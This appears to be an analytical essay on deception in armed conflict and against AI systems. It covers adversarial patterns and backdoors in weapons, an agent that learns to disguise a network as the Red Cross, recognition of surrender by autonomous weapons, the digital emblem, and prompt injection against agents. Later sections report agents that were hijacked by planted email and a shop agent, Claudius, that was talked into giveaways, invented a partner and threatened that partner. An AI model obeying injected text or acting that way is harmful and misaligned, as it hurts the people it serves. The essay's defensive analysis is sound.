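Deceptions can also make a weapon fire at people it should spare. In another of Kwik's fictional cases, Beta's enemy, Alpha, occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns. Beta prints turtle figurines with a pattern that makes the guns' software label them as rifles. A vendor at the market hands them out, and the guns kill dozens of civilians who are carrying them home. The public outcry forces Alpha to withdraw the guns. Researchers at MIT had already printed turtles that an ordinary image classifier labelled as rifles.

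Nobody exploited trust in legal protection here, so this is not perfidy. The question is which side attacked the villagers, since Alpha owned the guns and Beta only handed out figurines. The law places its strictest duties on the attacker, who has to check that the target is lawful, take precautions, and refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A side that only uses a countermeasure must take constant care to spare civilians but doesn't have to weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage. If each side can say that the other was the attacker, perhaps neither will weigh the two.

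Kwik proposes deciding the matter by what the deceiver wanted and could foresee, and sorts countermeasures into five strategies.

| Strategy | What the deceiver wants the system to do | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Fire at its owner's forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Fire at civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Waste its fire on anything else | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
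| False negative | Overlook or spare the deceiver's forces | Usually not |
| Random drop | Make more errors of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

The turtles cause a civilian false positive, since Beta wanted Alpha's guns to kill villagers and so discredit Alpha. By handing out the turtles, Beta used Alpha's guns to attack civilians, which Additional Protocol I forbids. The sunglasses cause a false negative. Kwik notes that some lawyers might call using them an attack too if it seriously weakened the enemy's military capacity, but the label would matter little, because making a weapon less violent adds little risk to civilians.

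The agnostic strategy is harder to judge. Kwik's example is the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German bombers to hit civilian neighbourhoods. Presumably Britain wanted only to draw the bombs away from military targets. Boothby calls such a redirection a "parry" and does not place an attacker's duties on the side responsible. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 text by another group of experts, is similarly lenient towards a hacker who foresees, but does not intend, that a weapon will strike indiscriminately.

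Kwik argues that foreseeable harm should be enough when the countermeasure targets AI, because even a careful owner often can't detect the pattern before the weapon fires. This is a good reason for a stricter rule. German officers could at least question a spy's report, but Alpha's officers could have examined the turtles closely without noticing anything wrong, so only Beta knew the villagers were in danger.

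Foreseeability also depends on timing. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model during training makes it behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. Because they can choose when and where to use the trigger, the resulting harm is likely to be foreseeable. Harm is less likely to be foreseeable if someone corrupts a weapon's training data to make the weapon generally more aggressive, and its owner deploys it a month later in a place the saboteur couldn't predict. Either way, the owner has to monitor its weapons and intervene if they start to endanger civilians.

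Proving after the event what a deceiver knew would be hard. Kwik suggests inferring it from the technique, since a backdoor with a precise trigger leaves little doubt that its maker wanted the result. But the deceiver can remove a printed pattern afterwards, and both sides may keep their evidence secret. Kwik acknowledges that the framework mainly helps those who want to know their duties before they act.

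### An agent that learns to pose as the Red Cross

The rules discussed so far depend on what somebody intended or foresaw. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, consider a case where nobody intended or foresaw anything in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). (IHL stands for international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war.)

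A military gives an AI agent the task of minimising successful attacks on its computer network. The agent learns by trial and error and can set up decoy systems. Past data may show that attackers target Red Cross systems less often, so the agent learns to make the military network look like a Red Cross network. Its operators did not ask for this and do not know about it.

Kwik and Wiese argue that this is feasible because agents can already use decoys creatively and their training rewards whatever reduces attacks. They don't report that any agent has done it. As in the compliance paradox, the enemy's good conduct makes the deception worthwhile. The disguise works only against attackers who respect the Red Cross, so an agent facing an enemy who ignored the emblem would have no reason to learn the disguise.

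The agent's disguise is unlikely to be perfidy, because the agent only defends a network and nobody intended to betray anyone's trust. Article 38 could still apply. On Kwik and Wiese's initial assessment, its ban on misusing emblems is absolute, so it doesn't matter that the operators neither intended nor foresaw the misuse. It also doesn't matter whether the disguise fools a person or another AI system. They quote a legal commentary under which improper use is a breach "whether or not deception was consummated".

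That passage doesn't fully support their argument, because it means that a deception doesn't have to succeed but leaves open whether somebody must have chosen to use the emblem. A better argument is that attackers who find military computers behind a Red Cross disguise have a reason to stop sparing real Red Cross computers, whether or not the operators knew about the disguise. The state also chose to deploy the agent and is better able than the Red Cross to prevent the misuse. These are good reasons to hold the state responsible for a breach, but not to convict an operator who didn't know about the disguise. If the operators discover it and leave it in place, they can no longer claim they didn't know.

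Kwik and Wiese conclude that an agent that makes the network look like an ordinary civilian one probably acts lawfully if it is only defending, because the disguise isn't a means of hurting or capturing anyone. Imitating the enemy's network is lawful if the ban on using enemy emblems applies only during attacks, but unlawful if the ban also covers shielding military operations, as it does in Article 39. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as an emblem in cyberspace. A red cross displayed on a website is a fairly clear case, but it is less clear whether a domain name, an internet address or a pattern of network traffic counts.

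Kwik and Wiese recommend additional human-supervised training to teach the agent which domains, signs and addresses it must never imitate. They acknowledge that this is technically difficult, partly because the agent has so many possible actions. A list of forbidden signs would also omit cues that people haven't noticed. An agent that can't use the red cross might still learn that attackers avoid networks with traffic like a hospital's, and imitate that traffic instead.

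## Signals that stay credible when an enemy could copy them

Hospitals, aid convoys and surrendering soldiers need signs that an enemy can recognise, but an enemy who can recognise a sign can usually copy it. Anyone with a stick and a pillowcase can make a white flag. Soldiers still hold their fire when they see one, and they are often right to, so something other than the difficulty of making a flag must keep most people who wave one honest.

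### When a signal separates honest senders from liars

Suppose being believed is worth *b*<sub>H</sub> to an honest sender and *b*<sub>L</sub> to a liar, and sending the signal costs them *c*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>L</sub>. Each sends it if the benefit exceeds the cost, so only honest senders use it when

*c*<sub>H</sub> < *b*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>L</sub> > *b*<sub>L</sub>.

A liar, like a spammer, bears a manipulation cost, which includes any punishment he expects. Suppose safe passage is worth 10 to a medical convoy and 6 to an army that disguises a supply column as one. If each loses 3 by using the sign, both will use it and the enemy learns little from it. If each loses 8, only the convoy will use it, but the convoy keeps just 2 of its 10. If the convoy loses 1 and the army loses 7, the sign separates them equally well and the convoy keeps 9.

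The classic version is the economist Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973). In its model, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones half as much. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying is worth 1. The less productive workers stay out if *y* is more than 1, and the more productive ones qualify if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even if the education teaches nothing. The signal can also be very wasteful, since at *y* = 1.8 the more productive workers spend 0.9 to gain 1.

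Biologists reached a similar idea separately. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a credible sign of health because it is a burden, and in 1990 Alan Grafen showed mathematically that this can work if the burden is heavier for a weak male than for a strong one. Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom (2001) corrected a common misreading of the theory by showing that an honest signal need not burden the sender, as long as lying would. This is important in war, where the people who most need to be believed may have no resources left for a burdensome signal.

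Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied the same reasoning to trust between people in "Trust in Signs" (2001). Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger cares about hidden qualities, such as honesty, but can see only outward signs of them, and so must also judge whether those signs are genuine. A sign proves that someone is trustworthy if every trustworthy person can bear the burden of showing it and no mimic can. If some mimics can bear it, the sign only makes trustworthiness more likely, and most signs in war are like this.

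### Four ways to make lying expensive

A liar's cost can come from the physical act of signalling, from cryptography, from a later check or from punishment.

| Support | Example | What lying costs | How a liar may still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical cost | A tank crew turns its gun away and climbs out | The use of the gun | Hidden comrades open fire |
| Cryptographic proof | A transponder answers an encrypted query | Stealing or breaking the key | He captures a working transponder |
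| Later verification | A warship searches a hospital ship | Discovery of hidden weapons | He acts before the search |
| Punishment | A court tries a soldier for a fake surrender | Prison | Nobody catches him |

A signal that puts its sender at a physical disadvantage works best when the disadvantage matters mainly to someone who is lying. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) explains that tank crews who want to surrender typically reverse the turret, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. Doing so deprives a crew planning an ambush of the means to carry it out, but a crew that has finished fighting no longer needs its gun.

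Cryptography can create an even larger difference, because the rightful owner of a key can use it with almost no effort, while a forger may be unable to produce a valid answer with any amount of effort. But a valid answer proves only that the sender has the key. Verification can test the claim itself, so the law of war lets warships search hospital ships. A search that comes after an ambush, however, can only identify the liar, which deters him only if somebody then punishes him or refuses to trust him again.

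The ban on perfidy helps keep the Red Cross emblem and the white flag credible by punishing people who use them to deceive. It relies on punishment partly because protective signs need to be easy to make. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026) explain in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* that the founders of the Red Cross chose a simple design partly so that people could reproduce it quickly in wartime with whatever they had. An expensive emblem would be harder to fake, but it would leave poor field hospitals unmarked.

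That added penalty may be too small. If a soldier gains 10 from a fake surrender and loses 100 if he is punished, the threat deters him only if he expects more than a 10% chance of punishment. Prosecutions for perfidy are rare. The enemy may retaliate by refusing later surrenders, but the victims will mostly be the soldier's comrades. Much of the deterrence therefore has to come from his training, his own army's discipline and his conscience.

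Machines could weaken the threat of punishment further. Sparrow points out that if a robot neither records nor transmits what it sees, a fake surrender to it may go unnoticed, and that destroying the robot may destroy the evidence. In the example above, faking a surrender becomes worthwhile if using robots lowers the chance of punishment from 15% to 5%.

### Surrendering to a machine

Soldiers have already surrendered to machines, but people were watching through them. In 1991 Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, signalled surrender to a US Navy drone spotting targets for a battleship's guns. In May 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its crew dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and it led him to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners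 in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. By its account, the Russians held up a cardboard sign when a second robot approached their dugout.

In each case a person saw the gesture and decided what it meant. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, considers what would happen if an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, had to interpret the gesture instead. For the sake of argument, Sparrow assumes that such weapons can already tell military targets from civilian ones.

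#### Why Sparrow thinks surrender is hard to recognise

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", abstains from hostile acts and doesn't try to escape. Sparrow breaks surrender down into three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and place himself under the enemy's control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that an enemy who overlooked it would be negligent or unreasonable. Like a promise, a sincere surrender takes effect by being expressed, and it turns a lawful target into a protected person.

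Gestures of surrender differ between countries and types of unit, so Sparrow argues that recognising surrender ultimately means recognising intentions. Since soldiers can fake surrender, a machine has to tell real intentions from feigned ones. If it can't and trusts every gesture, its targets will pretend to surrender whenever it catches them in the open and resume fighting once it has left. If it trusts none, it will kill people who have surrendered.

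A machine might detect that it has been tricked when a unit raises its hands and then opens fire. If the same unit raises its hands again, then before attacking, the machine would need extremely high confidence that the first surrender was a deliberate deception and that the unit intends to deceive again. The soldiers may have run out of ammunition since then, or may no longer want to fight.

Part of Sparrow's case is out of date. In 2015 machines had trouble recognising that a soldier had dropped his rifle, left cover and raised his hands, but software that tracks body positions has improved greatly since then. The problem of sincerity remains, because even an excellent camera records the same raised hands whether the surrender is real or faked.

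#### The reply from defenders of autonomous weapons

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, Wood (2026) replies that the law requires soldiers who want to surrender to express it clearly, and the other side has no duty to work out secret intentions. Recognised signals include laying down arms and raising hands, showing a white flag, and saying so aloud. Ships can lower their flags, and aircraft can waggle their wings. Wood says machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and cites claims that some South Korean sentry systems can demand surrender and recognise several signs of it.

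Wood adds that genuine surrender normally involves acts that remove the power to do harm, and that someone who shouts "I surrender" while still shooting isn't protected. The law also protects people whom an attacker *should* recognise as having surrendered, and what he should recognise depends on the information reasonably available to him. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at each enemy before firing, while a pilot flying past at high speed can't. Wood therefore thinks a weapon with poor sensors may be lawful in one operation and unlawful in another.

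This is a good answer to the objection that a machine must understand minds before it can spare anyone. The machine can hold fire when it sees the gesture, keep watching, and respond if the soldier picks up a weapon. The law requires much the same of a human guard. The answer does less to solve the problem of trickery, because if a machine always spares people who make the gesture, its enemies have a reason to fake it, which is the compliance paradox again.

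But the harm from being tricked depends on what the machine is protecting. An infantry patrol that accepts a false surrender may lose its soldiers, whereas a drone flying alone may be the only loss. Its owners can therefore have it spare every soldier who raises his hands, even if many of them are lying. If the drone is guarding a column of troops, the same error can get soldiers killed. Because a machine has no life to lose, it can be more patient than a frightened soldier when assessing a surrender, but only in some roles.

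An autonomous weapon may be unable to take prisoners. The drone near Bakhmut could lead its prisoner to people who took him into custody, but a weapon operating far behind the front may have nobody nearby to do this. Sparrow warns that soldiers could surrender to such a machine knowing that it can't capture them. If no crewed unit is near enough to take them prisoner, Sparrow thinks they may rightfully rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. This would look much like a trick to the machine's owners, who might come to distrust every surrender to a machine.

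#### Three standards of reliability

Sparrow describes three possible standards for how well a machine must recognise surrender. The empirical standard requires it to do about as well as soldiers do in the field. The reasonable expectation standard requires it to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered, which real soldiers often don't. The standard of perfection requires it to be right nearly every time.

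Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary troops recognise 80 of every 100 genuine surrenders and that conscientious troops would recognise 95. A machine that recognises 90 meets only the empirical standard. Using it in place of ordinary troops would save 10 more people in every 100, which is a strong argument for using it if the rules of war are judged by how much suffering they prevent. Sparrow thinks that people who see the rules as duties owed to each person should demand at least the reasonable expectation standard, because we owe a surrendering soldier no less when we send a robot. The case for perfection is that a surrendered soldier has a right to complete protection and that machines have no obvious upper limit on their performance. Sparrow does not choose between the three standards.

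The figure of 90 is also incomplete, because a weapon that never fired would spare all 100. Testers also have to report how often the machine accepts false surrenders, which they can measure only by having people try to fool it.

#### Surrender beacons

Sparrow considers using beacons to avoid the problem of recognising surrender visually. These electronic devices would broadcast an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. Aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry them. Equipping every infantry unit would be harder, and Sparrow calls it "wildly implausible" that insurgents and irregular militias could equip all their members.

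A beacon would also solve the problem only if states agreed that nobody could surrender to an autonomous weapon in any other way. Otherwise, the weapon would still have to recognise white flags and raised hands. But under such an agreement, a soldier whose beacon was broken or lost could not surrender to the machine, even if his intention would be clear to any human observer. Sparrow finds it debatable whether this would be acceptable. The law forbids ordering that there be no survivors, but no policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

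Even where everyone has a beacon, it makes surrender easier to detect but no more likely to be sincere, because someone faking surrender can press the button as easily as anyone else. Giving each beacon its own cryptographic key would help indirectly, because a record of the key's use could later show which unit had sent a false signal and so make punishment more likely. The key still couldn't show what the soldier intended.

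Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, suggest the reverse of a beacon, in which every portable weapon would carry a radio tag and autonomous weapons would treat anyone without a tag as protected. A wounded or surrendering soldier would need no equipment and would only have to get away from his rifle. They acknowledge that every state would have to take part and fit tags to all existing weapons. The larger difficulty is that the scheme fails the separation condition, because a soldier who removes or shields his rifle's tag gains protection from all these autonomous weapons and can still shoot. A missing signal would therefore be weak evidence that a person is harmless, just as it is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

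#### Limiting where the machine decides

Requiring a person to approve every attack would remove the need for the machine to judge. But as Sparrow notes, it would also make the weapon useless where communications fail or events move too fast for people, which is where armies most want autonomy. A machine that attacked only troops who were firing would rarely hit anyone who had surrendered, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when it came near. They would be entitled to do so, since holding fire in the hope of being overlooked isn't perfidy.

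Sparrow thinks the most promising option is to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender is rare or easy to recognise, such as attacks on submerged submarines. A heavy torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and if its target surrenders in that time, Sparrow calls the result a tragedy but not a war crime, because the person who fired it had checked that particular target. But nobody has checked the particular ship that an underwater drone meets after months of hunting across a wide area. Sparrow is undecided about whether a low enough risk could justify using such a drone.

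Sparrow and Wood are closer in practice than their arguments suggest. Both think that whether an army may use the weapon depends on where, when and against whom. They differ mainly on how much use would remain acceptable. Sparrow expects weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender to be ethically troubling in many valuable military roles, while Wood would weigh the risk case by case and thinks a critical mission may justify using a very limited system.

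### How many false flags restraint can survive

The earlier calculation for a patrol that sees raised hands also applies to white flags. Suppose the patrol counts being tricked as one unit of harm and killing a surrendering soldier as two. If a share *g* of the flags are genuine, firing at one causes 2*g* units of harm on average and trusting it causes 1 − *g*, so restraint is better while *g* is more than a third.

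Suppose that firing on a genuine flag of surrender does 2 units of harm and trusting a false one does 1. If 10 of every 100 flags are false, firing on all of them does 180 units of harm and trusting them all does 10, so restraint is easy to sustain. If 75 are false, firing does 50 units of harm and trusting does 75, so restraint collapses even though 25 of the 100 people are really surrendering.

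The patrol can get more evidence by ordering everyone to leave their weapons and walk into the open. Suppose 24 of the 25 genuine soldiers obey, but only 8 of the 75 liars do, because the other liars need their rifles for the ambush. Three-quarters of the people now standing in the open are genuine, and trusting them does 8 units of harm, while firing on them does 48. The order adds a physical demand that falls mainly on liars. Such demands can also exclude genuine soldiers, since the one who didn't obey may have been too badly wounded to walk.

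The law does not let the patrol shoot people with white flags whenever its estimate of *g* falls below a third. One reason is that the estimate will often be wrong. Soldiers who have just lost friends to a false surrender are likely to overestimate how common false surrenders are, much as air-defence gunners who had just been attacked were quick to see the next aircraft as hostile. Men who surrendered to a drone and later rejoined the fighting because nobody collected them might also be counted as liars. A commander who didn't want prisoners could deliberately exaggerate how common false surrenders are.

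The patrol's calculation also leaves out much of the harm done by firing. Sparrow notes that surrender saves lives on the winning side, because people who can't surrender fight on. If each genuine surrender also prevents one loss as bad as being tricked, the expected harm of firing at a flag is 3*g*, and the threshold falls from a third to a quarter. The patrol then breaks even at three false flags for every genuine one. This still leaves out later fights. When news spreads that the patrol shoots people who surrender, soldiers elsewhere will have less reason to surrender, and other patrols will have to fight them.

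The strongest reason is that Article 41 protects each person who surrenders, and he doesn't lose that protection because strangers in the same uniform lied last week. His own actions, such as hiding a weapon or moving towards cover, may justify firing, and Sparrow accepts that soldiers may attack when they can reasonably conclude that a surrender is false. Recent false surrenders nearby are part of the circumstances and can justify keeping a distance or ordering people to undress to the waist, but they can't by themselves justify killing everyone who raises his hands. A soldier's reasons for firing may be hard to reconstruct, but the designers of a machine that stopped honouring white flags below a set value of *g* would have to write that policy down. It would be hard to distinguish from an order to take no prisoners.

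### The authenticated digital emblem

Malicious software spreading through a hospital's network cannot detect a red cross painted on the roof. Since 2020, the ICRC has been working on an emblem that such software, or the people controlling it, could recognise. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organisation settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations. The emblem would mark the computer systems of medical services and of Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations.

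ICRC (2021) recognised that the emblem would soon be meaningless if copying it were as easy as downloading a picture. Digital signatures alone would not solve this, because anyone can generate keys and sign anything with them. Whoever checks the signature must be able to trace it to someone they have reason to trust.

#### What a valid emblem proves

*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026), a draft technical standard, describes how this would work. A hospital signs a short statement listing its internet addresses or domain names and the emblem's start and end dates. An authority, such as a government or an aid organisation, signs an endorsement that links the hospital's key to its name and confirms that it may issue emblems. The authority can limit which addresses the hospital may mark and how long each emblem lasts. In one example, the emblem is valid for about 31 days.

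An attacker who finds the emblem checks the signatures and dates, whether the addresses fall within the authority's limits, and whether he already trusts one of the keys. The results range from an unsigned claim to one endorsed by a trusted authority. A valid, endorsed emblem shows that an identified organisation claimed protection for particular addresses and that an authority vouched for its right to make such claims.

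Outsiders without the keys would find it practically impossible to forge this cryptographic signal. The cryptography also helps with punishing insiders who lie, because organisations have to record their main keys in public logs and can't later deny having used them. If a ministry endorsed a fake hospital, its signature would be evidence against the ministry.

Whom to trust remains a political question. Linker's draft gives no definite rule but suggests that a military unit might use the keys of its own state or its allies. But in a war, the authority vouching for the enemy's hospitals may be the enemy's own health ministry. An endorsement from a neutral organisation would carry more weight, but the ICRC does not want a central body to approve each use. D'Cunha and Vignati, who advise the ICRC, argue that the authorities responsible for each user must be free to decide when and where to show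 the emblem, as they are with the painted one. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that the project's next phase will have to settle who certifies humanitarian organisations.

The emblem also has to be safe for attackers to read. A pilot can look at a red cross without the hospital knowing, but a hacker who requests a digital certificate might reveal that he is inside the network, which would give him a reason not to check. D'Cunha and Vignati therefore require that nobody can detect the inspection. Linker makes the same point in a conference talk, *The Digital Emblem* (2026), observing that the emblem, unlike most security systems, is built for people the owner wants to keep out.

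#### How people have tested it

Linker, the lead designer, says the first test with NATO took place during a 2025 military exercise. This was probably Crossed Swords, in which about 240 participants from 40 nations practiced attacking and defending computer networks. Dall and Hladky, who directed it, list use of the emblem as part of the exercise in *Exercise Crossed Swords* (2025). Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies have also tried the prototype and that testing and refining it will take several more years.

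An exercise can show whether military hackers are able to find and check the emblem while they work, but not whether they would spare a marked system in a real war, because the participants have agreed to follow the organisers' rules. Linker says success depends on whether attackers are willing to take the signal into account. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that when armies adopted the Red Cross emblem in 1864, some people might have feared that it would draw fire to ambulances, but the opposite happened. The precedent is encouraging about armies that want to obey the law, but less so about criminals who extort ransoms from hospitals, since the emblem may help them find one.

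Legal support is also incomplete. Gisel says that states still have to write the digital emblem into the law of war, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol. Their duty to suppress misuse of the Red Cross emblems would then apply fully to the digital version. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* stresses that the emblem only makes existing legal protection visible, so a hospital without one remains protected.

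#### What it cannot prove

Linker's draft requires organisations to mark only systems they use solely for protected purposes. A valid signature doesn't show that the people who issue emblems obeyed this rule. A hospital server could also start relaying military orders the day after an honest official signed its emblem.

Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Digital Tokens*, show that designs such as ADEM rely on the honesty of whoever runs the marked systems. A dishonest administrator could make unprotected computers appear to be covered by a genuine emblem. To prevent this, they propose generating the proof inside a secure part of the device's processor that the administrator can't control. In their prototype, this adds about 144 milliseconds each time the device opens a secure connection. An attacker can then verify that the emblem belongs to the device he is examining, but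 only if he has already secretly broken into it. The method also depends on the secure hardware, whose keys researchers have sometimes extracted.

Liskij and colleagues explicitly leave aside attacks launched from a protected device. Their token can tie the emblem to a particular machine, but no signature can guarantee how the owner will use that machine.

The same would be true of a signed emblem on a vehicle. If the imagined convoy of uncrewed ambulances had carried one, the defenders could have ruled out a simple forgery and learned which authority had vouched for the vehicles. But the signature would have remained valid with armed drones inside. Someone would have had to stop the convoy and search the vehicles to find the drones in time.

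## How an AI agent should reason when others may be deceiving it

The defenders who let the false medical convoy through had trusted a signal that an enemy could send. AI agents can make the same mistake when they read email or deal with customers. An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal, using tools and information that others may have written. Developers build most current agents around a large language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

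Someone who wants to deceive an AI agent can give it reasons and instructions as well as false evidence, whereas a spammer can change only the evidence that a filter sees. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop that sells lamps. A fraudster can send it a faked photograph of a broken lamp, argue that the returns policy, properly read, covers a lamp he bought two years ago, or write something that the agent mistakes for an order from the shop. The last of these is prompt injection, which is placing text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. The material can be a web page, a calendar invitation or a shared document, so the outsider may never deal with the agent directly.

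A person may notice a classifier's wrong label in time, but an agent may act on its mistake before anyone can step in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked the company's browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

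### Asking what a deceiver would send

An agent deciding how much to trust a signal should consider how often a deceiver would send it now, not only how often past deceivers sent it.

Suppose 1 sender in 100 is a fraudster, and 20% of honest senders show a reassuring sign, such as quoting a correct order number. In the shop's records, only 1% of fraudsters showed it. Among 10,000 senders, 1,980 honest people and 1 fraudster would then show the sign, so seeing it lowers the probability of fraud from 1% to about 0.05%. Once fraudsters learn that the sign works and 90% of them copy it, 90 fraudsters show it along with the same 1,980 honest people, so seeing it raises the probability of fraud from 1% to about 4.3%.

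In symbols, let *p* be the share of senders who are fraudsters, *a* the share of fraudsters who would show the sign, and *h* the share of honest senders who show it. The probability that a sender with the sign is a fraudster is

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*h*].

| Fraudsters who show the sign | Probability of fraud if the sign is present | Probability of fraud if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 1.2% |
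| 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 0.13% |

If fraudsters show a sign of honesty as often as honest people do, the sign doesn't help an agent tell them apart. If fraudsters show it more often, its absence is some evidence of honesty, at least until they notice and change tactics.

An agent that relied on the old records would put the risk at 0.05% when it was 86 times as high. An agent can be more careful without being sure that fraudsters have started copying the sign. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that 90% of fraudsters now show the sign, and a 90% chance that the figure is still 1%. On average, it expects 9.9% of them to show the sign, which puts the probability of fraud at about 0.5%. The sign then cuts the risk by half, rather than to a twentieth as it did before.

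The agent can estimate *a* by asking whether a fraudster would know that the sign works, whether he could produce it, and whether producing it would leave him better off, as in the separation condition for honest signals. Anyone who has found the shop's packaging in a bin can quote an order number, but far fewer people can read out a code that the shop has just sent to the customer's phone.

What the agent should do also depends on the stakes. Suppose the shop gains $5 by serving an honest customer immediately instead of after a check. With 22 honest senders for every fraudster, skipping the check is worthwhile if a fraud costs less than 22 × $5 = $110. An agent that hadn't noticed the copying would assume 1,980 honest senders for every fraudster, so it could approve unchecked refunds of up to $9,900, ninety times the correct limit.

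Past attacks can also mislead developers who train an agent to resist new ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. OpenAI instead tries to anticipate attackers by training a language model to invent attacks on its browser agent, test them in a simulator and improve them. According to OpenAI, the model found strategies that had not appeared in outside reports or the company's human testing. This approach is closer to asking what a deceiver would do, but the model can read the agent's private reasoning and real attackers can't, so they may find different weaknesses.

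### Agents running shops and trading in markets

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an AI agent ran a small shop for employees who enjoyed trying to outwit it. The agent was the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. It ran the shop for about a month in 2025 in the company's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, did the physical work.

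Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions, but it was much less firm about money. Employees talked it into issuing many discount codes and giving away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. After one employee reasonably asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

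Claudius also distrusted an honest partner. It referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop. Claudius was too trusting of its customers and too suspicious of its partner, so making it more suspicious in general would have reduced the first problem but worsened the second.

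Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models, provided better tools and added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The chief executive refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

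Claudius remained easy to mislead about facts it hadn't checked. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee said an entire part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius accepted this without evidence and soon announced that a member of staff had been elected the real chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take back control.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the experiment, and the employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. The fall in discounts therefore can't be attributed to any single change. The experiment is better evidence of the kinds of claim that can fool an agent than of how often such claims succeed.

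*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) compared models under controlled conditions. Its simulated markets had up to 100 agents acting for customers and 300 acting for restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as live music. If a purchase met every requirement, the customer gained its value minus the price; otherwise, the customer lost the price.

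Some businesses described themselves honestly. Others used false credentials, invented reviews, frightening claims about competitors, or prompt injection in a weaker or stronger form. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, and a manipulative business typically received less than one payment on average out of a possible three. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did much worse, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. (All of these are models from 2025 or earlier.)

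Every model also favored the first offer it received, a weakness that a business could exploit without lying. The agents chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some conditions, so a business could win its order by answering fastest, even with a worse or more expensive meal.

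When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents started more conversations with unsuitable businesses and so received more poor offers early on. Telling an agent to "consult more sources" may therefore do little to protect it if it doesn't compare them properly.

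The businesses in these markets could not learn from their results, whereas a real seller whose fake reviews failed would try something else. The experiment therefore measures resistance only to a fixed set of tricks, as a test on the shop's old records of fraudsters would.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. The figures below for Anthropic's Claude Opus models come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models.

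| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The Gray Swan tests of 2025 and 2026 may not be identical, so the figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 are only roughly comparable, but the improvement is still large.

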